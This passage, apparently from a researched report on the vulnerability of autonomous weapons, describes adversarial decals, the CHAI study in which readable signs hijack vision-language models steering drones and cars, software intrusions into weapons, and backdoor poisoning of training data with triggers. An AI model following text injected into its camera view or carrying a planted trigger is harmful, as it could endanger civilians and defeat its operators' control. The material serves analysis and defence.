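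In their simulations, the decal worked less often from farther away and at wider angles from vertical. Against one model, with the camera looking almost straight down, it succeeded 69% of the time from 19–30 metres but only 4% from 50–63 metres. It never succeeded when the camera was more than 60 degrees from vertical. Some of the apparent success in this kind of research comes simply from covering part of the vehicle. With standard object detectors, a plain decal of the same size accounted for between half and nine tenths of the successes.

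Nearly all this work is about hiding vehicles. In *ARMOR* (2026), too, the attacker wants their own car to escape detection. Hartnett and colleagues did look for false detections, but they counted any false object. None of these aerial tests tried to get a civilian car identified as a particular military vehicle, which an enemy would have to do to make a drone attack the people in the car.

### CHAI: instructions on a sign

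Some robots now use vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words. Such a model can read a sign in the camera image and treat the words as an instruction. In *CHAI* (short for "command hijacking against embodied AI"), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied how to exploit this. None of the systems they attacked was a weapon.

Their attacker cannot touch the robot or break into its software, and can only put readable text where its camera will see it. The attacker can query the same model beforehand and knows the instructions the robot's makers have given it, but not the model's internal workings. CHAI designs the sign in two steps:

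1. A second language model proposes short phrases. The program puts each phrase into a set of images, checks whether the target model gives the answer the attacker wants, and passes the results back so that the next proposals improve. This produces a list of promising phrases.
2. An optimisation program tries combinations of phrase and colour and concentrates on those that work best. It looks for one sign that succeeds across many images, because the attacker can't know exactly what the camera will see.

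The researchers tested the method on GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download. They chose three tasks:

- In drone landing, the model had to choose the safer of two roofs, one crowded with people and one empty. The attacker put a sign on the crowded roof.
- In driving, a system called DriveLM decided what a car should do next, based on photographs of real streets. The sign was meant to produce a dangerous choice, such as driving on while people were crossing.
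- In aerial tracking, a system called CloudTrack searched for a police car. The attacker put text on an ordinary civilian car.

The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's preferred answer on images not used to design the signs.

| Task | Model | Without a sign | With a CHAI sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 71% |
| Drone landing | InternVL | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
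| Driving | InternVL | 33% | 51% |
| Aerial tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 91% |
| Aerial tracking | InternVL | 15% | 67% |

InternVL made many of these mistakes without any attack, so the last column overstates how much the signs changed its answers. The signs had a larger effect on GPT-4o, the more accurate model, and the researchers attribute this to its better ability to read text. If they are right, better models will not necessarily be safer from this attack. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the experiments did not test the much stronger models released since.

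The sign's wording mattered most, but its appearance could also matter a lot. In the landing task with GPT-4o, when tested on the images used to design the signs, a good phrase succeeded about 26% of the time in plain colours and 73% in optimised colours. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* puts the landing result at 68%. It quotes Alvaro Cardenas, one of the lead researchers, as saying that they do not fully understand why such models respond this way. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so an attacker could choose a language that few people nearby would understand.

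The researchers also ran two tests in which a model's answers controlled, or could have controlled, a vehicle. In a flight simulator, a drone had always chosen a safe roof over a hazardous one, but it landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when that roof bore the words "Safe to land". In a university corridor, they placed a small robot car behind another and printed signs that told it to proceed. GPT-4o gave the command to drive on in 4% of photographs without a sign, 88% with a sign on the car in front and 93% with a sign beside that car. InternVL gave it in 17%, 54% and 42%, respectively. One GPT-4o response included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but its conclusion, based on the sign, was that it was safe to go.

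The tracking task is the closest to a weapon attacking the wrong people. CloudTrack first finds all the cars in view, then uses the vision-language model to pick the one that matches the description. The attacker chose a black civilian sports car and put "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on it, and the model identified it as the police car the drone was looking for. A weapon that used such a model to look for an enemy's vehicles might be fooled in the same way, although false markings could also deceive a human observer.

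A conventional adversarial patch did much worse at this kind of redirection. In the landing task, tested against another model, LLaVA, it succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the image. It succeeded 40% of the time when it covered 64%, but a patch that size is far too large to be practical.

The study has limits. It used just over a hundred images, many of them from simulators, and its only physical robot was a small car indoors. The attacker knew the robot's instructions, a considerable advantage that helped in finding the "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" wording. The models were general-purpose products not trained for these tasks, and a military might train its own or prevent text in the scene from influencing targeting. For drones, the sign has to be large enough to read from the air, so people on the ground may notice it and take it down.

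### A rule the enemy knows

A rule in Reifschneider's study of drone boats shows how behavioural hacking, which needs no false signal or image, could work. Since a hostile boat can disguise itself as a pleasure craft, the system compares the camera's label with the boat's movement on radar. It flags a "recreational" boat that travels faster than 21.9 knots or closes on the protected site at more than 10.9 knots.

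In the study, the rule only produces an alert. If an autonomous gun used it to decide when to fire, an enemy who knew the two limits could keep an attacking boat below both, and the boat would take about 31 minutes to cover the last six nautical miles. The enemy could also make the gun fire on civilians by giving them a reason to hurry. If shelling at sea sent pleasure boats racing for the harbour, they would exceed the limit and the gun would fire at them, even though the camera had correctly identified them and the radar had correctly measured their speed.

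Such a provocation would not have to change much, because some innocent boats already break the rule. In Reifschneider's test on recorded traffic from the US coast, the two checks together flagged 12.3% of harmless approaches by recreational boats and 4.9% of harmless approaches overall. Those false alarm rates are tolerable for an alert that someone will investigate, but too high for an automatic decision to shoot.

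Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, compare automatic combat to a martial art. A trained fighter strikes by reflex when the opponent's guard drops, because stopping to think would take too long. An opponent who knows about this reflex can exploit it by dropping the guard on purpose. They expect autonomous weapons to respond so fast that people can analyse most engagements only afterwards. They recommend using several different models and changing them regularly, because identical software shares the same flaws.

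Commanders need to know what a weapon will do before they send it out, so making it less predictable has a drawback. Feldman and colleagues themselves want systems that predictably do the right thing. A weapon can follow a strict rule without the enemy knowing its exact limits, but the enemy may discover them by watching how the weapon responds or by examining a captured one.

### From confusing a weapon to steering it

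There is weaker evidence that an enemy can steer a weapon to a chosen target than that an enemy can confuse it. The turtle, the false traffic signs and CHAI's police car each made a system give a particular wrong answer, so steering is possible in principle. But the attackers had access to the model itself in the turtle experiment, and they knew the robot's instructions in CHAI.

Attackers also do much better when they know exactly what the camera will see. Shrestha and colleagues hid the vehicle in all 24 simulated images when they designed a separate printable decal for each, but in only 10 when they used one decal for all vehicles and views. Similarly, CHAI's landing signs designed for a single view worked 84% of the time in that view but 48% of the time on new images, where the general-purpose sign worked 71% of the time. An enemy waiting for a drone will rarely know its height, angle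 and moment of arrival.

The chance that a weapon fires depends on its engagement rule as well as on how often a pattern fools it in a single image. Suppose a pattern makes a civilian car look like a target in 82% of frames, the same success rate as the turtle in its photographs, and that the frames are independent. If the weapon fires only after ten matching frames in a row, the chance that the first ten all match is about 14%. If it fires after a single match, even a pattern that works in 5% of frames has a 40% chance of drawing fire within ten. Successive video frames are not independent, since a pattern that fails from one angle will probably fail in the next frame too. Still, the calculation shows that when a weapon fires after very few matches, creating a false target can be easier than hiding a real one, because a hidden tank has to stay hidden in every frame.

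Hartnett and colleagues suggest judging such attacks by whether the enemy has an easier way to get the same result. Anyone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign down. Houthi forces in the Red Sea have used fishing boats and dummy crews to disguise drone boats, which requires no knowledge of the defender's software. An enemy who wants a drone to attack a civilian truck might do better to paint the truck like an army truck than to design an adversarial pattern.

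The failures in the field don't prove real weapons are safe. Hartnett and colleagues used models that took no more than eight hours to train, and a state with captured weapons could test its patterns on the actual software. Height may also protect a weapon less than their result suggests, because an attacking drone descends towards its target, and Shrestha and colleagues recorded their only physical success at a simulated height below 19 metres. They estimate that distinguishing a 12% success rate from zero would take around a hundred pairs of photographs under fixed conditions. Testing whether a pattern can draw an attack onto a civilian vehicle would also require the weapon's real software and engagement rule.

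## How exposed are military systems to takeover through software?

An enemy who can change a weapon's software, or the orders it receives, does not need to deceive its sensors with false signals or images. The three main routes of attack are the command link between the weapon and its operators, the software itself (including the parts that suppliers write), and the data used to train a machine-learning model to recognise targets.

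Breaking into a military system does not always give an intruder control of it. Crashing a drone's computer, for example, only disrupts the drone. To make the drone attack particular people, the intruder must reach the functions that steer and aim it, understand them, and keep the rest of the drone working.

| Route | What an attacker needs | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Command link | A transmitter within range, and either the link's secret key or a flaw in the receiver | Usually disruption; control if the weapon accepts forged orders |
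| Software and suppliers | Access to a connected network, a maintenance computer or a supplier's code | Disruption or control, depending on which functions the intruder reaches |
| Training data | A way to add or relabel examples before training ends | Lower accuracy, or a chosen error that the attacker can trigger later |

### The command link

Operators usually send orders to a drone by radio. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the messages. Authentication adds a code that only someone with the secret key can compute, which lets the drone reject orders from anyone else. An enemy without the key can still jam the link, and the drone then does whatever its designers programmed it to do when it loses contact. To give the drone orders, the enemy has to steal the key, find a mistake in how the link uses the key, or find a link without authentication.

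An attacker can also use the receiver to get into the software behind it. The receiver runs a program that interprets incoming messages, and a message that triggers an error in this program may cause it to run the attacker's instructions. If the error occurs before the program checks the message's authentication code, the attacker does not need the key.

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, has studied attacks that carry malicious data in radio emissions. According to its *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, relatively simple attacks of this type critically disrupted missions in fiscal year 2023. Some of the effects it studied came from attacks on data buses, which carry messages between the computers inside an aircraft, ship or vehicle. The office also collected two years of data on possible effects on the transponders that identify aircraft in combat. Interfering with identification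 could plausibly lead to friendly fire, but the published account does not mention testers redirecting a weapon.

### An hour to get in, a day to take control

The most detailed public evidence on weapon software comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) draws on reports of security tests that the military ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons under development, and on interviews with test organisations, the National Security Agency and officials from nine weapons programmes. Nearly all the major programmes that the military tested in those years had flaws that could endanger their missions.

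In one test, two people needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up on the internet. One team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens in real time. Another displayed a message instructing users to insert two quarters to continue.

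Other tests only disrupted the systems. Scanning, a basic way to find out what is running on a system, made parts of some systems shut down, and one team had to stop a test for safety reasons after a scan. Some programmes did better, including one whose weapon kept out remote attackers, though not people with physical access to it.

The operators often did not notice the testers' intrusions. One team worked for several weeks without detection, and another went unnoticed even though it deliberately made its activity obvious. When testers rebooted a system to imitate an attack, its operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. On another system, the intrusion alarm worked correctly but was always red, so people had stopped paying attention to it.

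Some programme officials thought the tests unrealistic because testers had received design information and access that an enemy would lack. This is a fair objection to the one-hour figure, but it doesn't apply to default passwords that anyone can find online. Test organisations and National Security Agency officials replied that a real enemy has more time and money than testers do. One test lasted 41 hours, while a determined state could work on a weapon for months or years. The tests also did not cover counterfeit parts, and testers sometimes could not attack contractors' networks or use classified ones.

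GAO withheld the weapons' names and the details of their flaws, so it is unclear whether "full control" included aiming or firing. It also did not say that any of them was autonomous. The makers may have fixed some of the flaws before the weapons entered service, but they did not always act on warnings. One programme had corrected only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the remaining ones to take control again.

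GAO's follow-up report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), credits the Pentagon with more testing but criticises its contracts, which matter because contractors have to deliver only what a contract requires. Defense Daily reported that the auditors had reviewed five programmes: a radar, an anti-jamming device, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile. Three had no cybersecurity requirements when the military awarded their contracts.

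### DOT&E's findings since 2014

In its 2014 review of more than 40 systems, DOT&E found flaws that earlier technical testing could have removed, including outdated software, weak passwords and unnecessary network services, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Michael Gilmore, then the office's director, concluded that nearly all the weapons tested that year were significantly vulnerable, as cited by Vignard.

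By fiscal year 2018, red teams (testers who act as the enemy) from the Pentagon's operational test and evaluation office, DOT&E, were finding it harder to break into military networks. Edwards (2019) reported in *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* that the office nevertheless estimated that defences were not improving faster than the abilities of potential adversaries. In its report on fiscal year 2022, DOT&E endorsed the assumption that enemies have already breached the Pentagon's networks, citing years of its own assessments.

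The 2023 exercises show why that assumption matters. Most commands DOT&E assessed defended the edge of their networks effectively, but red teams that got past these defences generally succeeded. The exercises tested headquarters, networks and missions more than individual weapons, so they cannot show how often an intruder could get from a headquarters network into a drone. The red teams were also understaffed and had lost many of their most experienced members.

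DOT&E's latest report, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), rated six of 12 systems survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable. The poor ratings were mainly due to vulnerability to cyber attack. Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems (30%) were rated survivable. The rise to 50% is weak evidence of improvement because the new group is so small. If the true rate were still 30%, six or more of 12 systems would be rated survivable about 12% of the time. The ratings also cover missiles, jamming and other threats, so they don't measure the share of weapons that can be hacked.

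Future reports from the Pentagon's weapons-testing office may reveal less because its staff is being cut. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth began reducing the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. By February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects in a fast-track programme for new equipment. Some of its staff feared that the armed services would use the fast track to avoid tests. In June 2026, GAO found that the cuts limited how deeply and widely the office could examine weapons.

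### Suppliers and the Army's battlefield network

An attacker can also get into a weapon through the companies that supply its parts. If the attacker inserts a backdoor, a hidden way in, into a widely used component, the weapon's owner will install it along with the component. The attacker needs access to the supplier's code, a change that reviewers will miss, and enough knowledge of the finished weapon to use the backdoor. The attacker's control can range from very little to full, depending on the component's permissions and how well the rest of the software isolates it.

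Vignard notes that much of the new technology in autonomous weapons comes from private companies, and that militaries often have to add strong security to civilian products afterwards. An accidental flaw in the code can be as useful to an attacker as a deliberate backdoor. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) adds that many military AI systems rely on models and tools from civilian research, whose developers may not know about the military use.

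The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control platform (NGC2) shows how hard this exposure is to manage. NGC2 connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, and its applications help with planning, drone operations and tracking forces, but it is not itself a weapon. The arms maker Anduril leads its development, with partners including Microsoft and the data company Palantir.

On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, called it "very high risk" in an internal memo. Reuters saw the memo and reported on it in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' U.S. army memo* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). Chiulli warned that an enemy was likely to gain lasting, undetectable access. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of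 what users did. It also hosted outside applications that the Army had not checked. One had 25 serious flaws, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated version and that the developers had already dealt with the problems during normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, which does not contradict Chiulli's findings about access and outside applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the assessment had helped the Army rank and reduce the weaknesses. The published findings concern access to information, and none describes an intruder firing or redirecting a weapon.

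By August 2026 the platform had grown to more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Army officials said every application now goes through code scans and a risk assessment before use, and that they had excluded suppliers who could not meet the security requirements. In a recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. The Army is describing its own programme, but if its account is accurate, it has corrected part of what Chiulli criticised. However, one detection does not show how many intrusions the monitoring would miss.

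Independent checks of suppliers remain uncommon even where testers have asked for them. For several years, DOT&E has recommended that the Air Force assess the supply chain of new software for its air operations centres, where commanders plan and direct air missions. The Air Force did not make this assessment in fiscal year 2025. Testers who visited one centre in February 2025 could not collect usable data on the software, partly because the office that manages it gave them too little support.

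### Poisoned training data

An attacker who poisons training data changes what a model learns, so the weapon can make the mistake the attacker chose even when its code is exactly as its makers intended. In the simplest form, the attacker mislabels many examples, which makes the model less accurate. This disrupts the weapon but also shows up in testing.

A backdoor in a model is harder to find. The attacker adds examples that contain a particular mark, called a trigger, and gives them all the same false label. Training adjusts the model to minimise its total error on the honest and poisoned examples together:

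Σ loss(f(x), y) + Σ loss(f(x′), t)

The first sum covers the clean examples, each an image x with its correct label y. The second covers the attacker's examples, each an image x′ containing the trigger, with the false label t. The function f is the model, and the loss measures how wrong its answer is. The model can make both sums small by labelling ordinary images correctly and answering t whenever the trigger is present.

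Suppose a military trains a model on 100,000 pictures of vehicles, and an attacker adds 500 pictures of civilian cars with an orange square on the roof, labelled "military truck". In this invented example, about 0.5% of the training pictures are poisoned. If one ordinary picture in a million contains such a square, a tester who tries 10,000 ordinary pictures has about a 1% chance of seeing one. The model could score very well on the test and still mistake any car with an orange square on its roof for a target.

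A backdoor lets an attacker choose a model's weakness, whereas an adversarial example exploits one the model already has. The pattern that triggers the backdoor can therefore be large and simple, which might help it work from heights where intricate printed patterns fail. But the attacker must either tamper with the training data or supply a model that somebody else trains further, in which case the backdoor has to survive that training. The attacker also has to put the trigger on the victims before the weapon arrives.

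An enemy might manage this without touching the data. Militaries train their models on pictures of enemy vehicles, and the enemy decides what those vehicles look like. If it painted the same symbol on all its tanks for years, a model might come to rely on the symbol. The enemy could then paint the symbol on a bus, and the model might mistake the bus for a tank. Every label in the training data would be correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the problem.

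*ODPure* describes "ghost" objects produced by poisoned object detectors, which do the same job as the software that finds vehicles in a drone's camera image. These detectors resemble a targeting system more closely than a chatbot does, but the paper does not prove that anyone could poison a real weapon's detector. A military may guard its images closely and combine the detector with other sensors. As late as fiscal year 2023, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, was still developing methods for testing military AI and planning how to train its red teams to attack it.

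### Why autonomy makes exposure worse

Autonomous weapons have the same software flaws as other weapons, but their owners are less likely to notice or repair those flaws in time. One reason is that, as Vignard warns, these weapons may be deployed out of contact for long periods. GAO's findings suggest that repairs are slow even for weapons within reach. One programme was supposed to install security updates within 21 days of their release, but fully testing an update could take months. Some weapons could receive updates only after returning to particular locations.

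The owner also can't easily inspect a neural network's reasoning. Its answer comes from calculations across many layers, and Vignard wrote in 2017 that these were too complex for anyone to trace back and explain the result. Simmons-Edler and colleagues doubt that anyone can audit such models with high confidence. An engineer can read what a suspicious line in an ordinary program does, but a backdoor in a model may be spread over millions of numbers that have no obvious meaning individually.

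Operators may also mistake tampering for the surprising but sound behavior of a learning system. In one of the military tests that GAO reviewed, a crew using ordinary software similarly mistook a deliberate reboot for another crash. That crew was sitting in front of its system, but a distant autonomous weapon may have nobody nearby to become suspicious. If other weapons share its code, the same flaw may go unnoticed in all of them.

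Removing human operators closes some routes of attack. Remote operators use terminals, passwords and a command link, all of which an intruder can attack, and GAO calls the people who operate weapons a significant source of vulnerability. But removing operators, like cutting the radio link, does not stop an enemy from altering the software before launch.

### Automated searches for flaws

Finding a usable software flaw once took skilled people months. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which programs had to find and repair flaws in seconds while looking for weaknesses in their opponents. Vignard reports that the Pentagon later hired the team behind the winning program, Mayhem, to look for flaws in military software. AI has since become far better at writing and analysing code, and both attackers and defenders can use it.

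Defenders have an advantage in the search for flaws because they have the weapon's source code and can start before it enters service. But they have to install each repair on the weapon, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. Suppose an enemy has a 1% chance each month of finding a usable flaw. Its chance of finding one is 3% within three months and 21% within two years. If better tools raise the monthly chance to 3%, these figures rise to 9% and 52%.

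If the owner in this invented example could remove all the flaws known to the enemy every three months, the enemy's chance of having a usable one would stay at or below 9%, even with the better tools. Real updates don't remove every flaw, and the owner would have to reach the weapon eight times in two years to install them.

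## Has a weapon ever been turned on the wrong target this way?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an enemy deliberately manipulating an autonomous weapon into attacking noncombatants, though several events come close. Iran may have spoofed the American drone it captured in 2011, but the drone was unarmed. Russian interference has probably diverted many armed Ukrainian drones into neighbouring countries, but people seem to have chosen those drones' targets beforehand, and no one has proved that Russia meant them to hit anything there.

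The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no weapon has ever been turned on the wrong target this way. Few autonomous weapons have been used, so enemies have had few opportunities to spoof one. Both sides would also have reasons to keep a successful attack secret, since the attacker would not want to help the owner fix the flaw, and the owner would not want other enemies to learn that the weapon can be fooled.

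Investigators may not be able to determine why a drone went off course. In August 2025 a Ukrainian attack drone crashed in a field in Estonia, probably after flying in a straight line from Russia through Latvia. According to ERR News' *Crashed drone in Tartu County*, investigators found traces of explosives and no sign that anyone had aimed the drone at Estonia, but they could not establish its exact route or who was responsible. They closed the case because any further evidence would have had to come from Russia.

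First reports can be wrong about even basic facts. When drones crashed in Finland in spring 2026, officials named models much larger than the drones that had actually crashed. Defence24's *Fallen drone mystery* questioned whether the drones could have come from Ukraine, though Finnish investigators later confirmed that they had. *Latvia Explains the Drone Blast* (Teige, 2026) reported that Latvia's armed forces had concluded that another intruding drone, on 1 November 2026, was probably a Russian Geran-type. According to УНІАН's *Українських ударні дрони прилетіли у Фінляндію*, Lithuanian intelligence believes Russia is considering attacks on Baltic infrastructure with captured Ukrainian-made drones. Debris from such an attack could look just like that of a stray Ukrainian drone, so it might not show who launched it.

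### The RQ-170 and the Texas experiment

In December 2011 Iran announced that it had brought down an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone, and showed it on television, apparently almost intact. The United States did not deny losing the drone, and President Obama asked for it back, but how Iran got it is disputed.

An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that month that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's command link, which made it switch to autopilot, and had then fed it false GPS positions so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. The engineer said the two sites differed in height by a few metres, which damaged the drone's underside on landing. American officials blamed a malfunction.

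The drone's good condition fits the engineer's story, but it could also have come down fairly gently after a fault. To spoof it, Iran would have had to get past the encryption and inertial sensors that normally protect a military drone's navigation. Each government had a reason to prefer its own account, since Iran wanted credit for a feat and the United States did not want to admit a weakness. Iran certainly captured the drone, but it has never published technical evidence of the spoofing, which remains possible but unproven.

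There is much better evidence for a small experiment in June 2012. Todd Humphreys and other researchers from the University of Texas at Austin spoofed their own helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, in a test for the Department of Homeland Security. From a hilltop more than half a kilometre away, they transmitted counterfeit GPS signals that made the hovering drone calculate that it was rising. The autopilot compensated by making the drone descend, and a safety pilot had to take over to prevent a crash.

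The experiment showed that an outsider can move a flying drone without breaking into its software. But the drone used unencrypted civilian GPS and carried no weapon, and the researchers knew exactly where it was. Making a drone lose height is also much easier than guiding it to a chosen building. In 2013 Humphreys's team went further and gradually steered a yacht off course in the Mediterranean with its owner's consent, but a yacht is slow and the team was on board.

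### Stray drones in Finland and Estonia

Russia and Ukraine both jam and spoof satellite navigation to protect themselves from each other's drones. Some Russian attack drones have flown into Belarus after Ukraine interfered with their navigation. In 2026, when Ukraine stepped up its attacks on Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland, more drones strayed into NATO countries. Forsal's *Ukraińskie drony spadły na kraje NATO. Sąsiad Rosji traci cierpliwość* cites the Finnish military's figure of about 2,500 drones sent towards targets in the area in one week at the end of March.

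Finland has published the clearest findings. Four Ukrainian drones, all carrying explosives, crashed there in March and April without injuring anyone or damaging property. Ukraine apologised and said it had not directed any drones towards Finland, DW reported. In September, Finnish police and border guards concluded that strong jamming over the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had thrown the drones off course, according to Reuters' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*. They said the drones had not been meant for Finland, and the prosecutor found no grounds for criminal charges.

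The Finnish agencies blamed jamming and did not mention spoofing. A drone that has lost its position drifts with the wind and the errors of its other sensors, so nobody can use jamming alone to bring it down on a chosen place. The best-documented cases are therefore among those that least resemble deliberate redirection.

The evidence from Estonia is less clear. At 3:43 a.m. on 25 March, a drone struck the chimney of the Auvere power station, less than 50 kilometres from the Russian port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night. The explosion injured no one and did not affect the plant's output. The head of Estonia's security service said the drone was Ukrainian, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). Within about 48 hours, another Ukrainian drone came down in Lithuania, and one entered Latvia from Russia and exploded. A Latvian officer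 said the drone in Latvia had most likely strayed or suffered electronic interference.

Estonia's prosecutors later closed the Auvere case without confirming where the drone came from. They had consulted Ukrainian experts and ordered a forensic examination, but the explosion had left too little to identify the drone reliably, according to ERR News' *Investigation finds no deliberate activity aimed against Estonia in Auvere drone incident*. The security service found no indication of a deliberate act against Estonia. The attack on Ust-Luga still makes a Ukrainian drone the most likely explanation, but without proof of whose drone it was, investigators had little chance of establishing whether someone had spoofed its navigation.

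On 19 May a Romanian fighter jet on a NATO mission shot down a Ukrainian drone over southern Estonia. Estonia's military said Russia had been using heavy electronic warfare at the time, including GPS spoofing and jamming, according to Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026). A drone alert in Latvia the same day stopped trains and national school exams near the Russian border, although no drone had struck anything.

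### The oil depot at Rēzekne

The strike most like the feared scenario happened on 7 May 2026, when several Ukrainian drones crossed into Latvia from Russia and two hit an oil storage site in the eastern city of Rēzekne. They damaged a civilian site in a friendly country but killed or injured no one. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reported that the depot was empty.

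Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said three days later that investigations had proved that Russian electronic warfare was "deliberately diverting Ukrainian drones from their targets in Russia". BB.lv's *Дроны упали в Резекне, а удар пришелся по Риге* (2026) reports that Latvian analysts could not rule out that someone had deliberately steered the drones to the depot. They thought it more likely that the drones were flying to GPS coordinates when a counterfeit signal pushed them off course.

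Two drones with the same programmed target and the same error in their position would come down in the same place, so two hits on one depot don't prove that anyone chose it. It is still a striking coincidence that they hit an oil depot, since Ukraine was attacking oil facilities in Russia.

Russia could have aimed the drones at the depot only if it knew their programmed target, which it might have guessed because Ukraine was repeatedly attacking the same few ports. Onboard image recognition could also explain the coincidence, since a drone with software like the Zaporizhzhia drone's might find fuel tanks in the wrong country after receiving a false position. There is no public evidence that the Rēzekne drones had such software. If they did, the strike would be a much closer example of a misled autonomous weapon, whether or not Russia planned it.

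### Did Russia aim the drones?

Russia certainly interferes with satellite navigation in the region. Finland's transport and communications agency, Traficom, recorded more interference in spring 2026 and sent Russia new reports about it (*Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland*, 2026). This interference probably sent many of the drones astray. It is much less certain that Russia wanted them to strike NATO countries.

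After the shootdown over Estonia, Ukraine's foreign ministry spokesperson, Heorhii Tykhyi, said Moscow was intentionally redirecting drones to the Baltic countries and stepping up its propaganda (Interfax-Ukraine, *MFA on drone incident in Estonia*, 2026). Sybiha had already said in March that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia wanted to undermine support for Ukraine. That would be a plausible motive, but neither statement included technical evidence. Ukraine was also apologising for its own drones, so it had an interest in shifting some of the blame to Moscow.

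Estonian officials have mostly claimed less. On 31 March, Colonel Uku Arold said that Russia was repelling Ukrainian attacks partly by diverting the drones, according to ERR News' *EDF*. On this account, Russia was deliberately defending its ports, which it could do without caring where the drones came down. In June, Hanno Pevkur, then Estonia's defence minister, also blamed Russian electronic warfare but acknowledged that Estonia did not know this for certain, according to 24 Канал's *Маємо свої плани* (2026).

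Pevkur's successor, Martin Herem, gave the fullest figures in December, in ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026). He said that 39 drones had entered Estonian airspace on 12 days of the year, most for only minutes. Six had come down in Estonia, including the one the Romanian jet destroyed. Thousands of drones had attacked nearby Russian targets over the same period. Even if there had been only the 2,500 from that one week in March, fewer than 2% would have entered Estonia.

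These figures suggest that most of the intrusions were a by-product of the fighting near the border, but they don't rule out that Russia steered a few drones on purpose. Estonia also can't track every drone's whole route, because its radars detect aircraft below 100 metres only intermittently. Herem thought the drones had entered Estonia unintentionally and listed possible causes including mistakes in their settings, technical faults and Russian air defence, whether electronic or physical. Military Times pointed out that a small navigational error can also become a large one over flights of up to 1,000 kilometres.

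The intrusions of 11 November show how hard it is to infer intent from a drone's path. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four drones entered Baltic airspace that night and that NATO scrambled jets. One had crossed Lithuania and Latvia before it reached Estonia, and Herem said nobody could give a substantiated explanation of why. ERR News' *Defense minister* reports that others reached Ust-Luga, turned west and circled over the Gulf of Finland, and that some briefly crossed into Estonian airspace. The circling could fit interference near the port, but it does not look like an attempt to aim the drones at anything in Estonia.

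Latvia has generally gone no further than blaming interference. When allied jets shot down a Ukrainian drone there on 14 August, the armed forces said it had entered from Belarus, most likely because of Russian electromagnetic warfare, according to the defence ministry statement *Balvu novadā notriektais drons bija Ukrainas bezpilota lidaparāts*. They withheld the drone's model to avoid affecting Ukraine's operations. Such secrecy about a friendly country's weapons can leave outsiders unable to check an official explanation.

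### The diplomatic consequences

The Rēzekne strike injured nobody but contributed to the fall of Latvia's government. Defence minister Andris Sprūds resigned on 10 May at the request of Prime Minister Evika Siliņa, who announced her own resignation four days later. Much of the anger was about Latvia's defences. The military had not intercepted the drones because it could not guarantee the safety of people below, and residents reportedly received alerts only after the danger had passed, according to Kyiv Independent's *How a Ukrainian air assault on Russia led to the resignation*. The drones triggered the crisis, but existing strain in the coalition also contributed to it.

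Ukraine, which owned the drones, suffered less political harm. It apologised, offered to send experts, and kept in daily contact with Baltic governments about the incidents. Estonia advised it to choose other attack routes. Pevkur warned that there was "no need to jeopardize the support of Estonians to Ukraine", and Poland's defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said Ukraine had to be more precise, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026). Former Estonian president Toomas Hendrik Ilves thought public opinion would start to change if the incidents continued.

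The allies still defended Ukraine's right to attack military targets in Russia, and generally held Russia responsible because it had started the war. Костенко (2026), in *В Естонії прокоментували падіння на території НАТО українських дронів*, reported that Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said in June that stray drones were worth tolerating to defeat Russia. No one in the Baltic states had died in the incidents before he said this, and he might have judged differently after a strike that killed many people.

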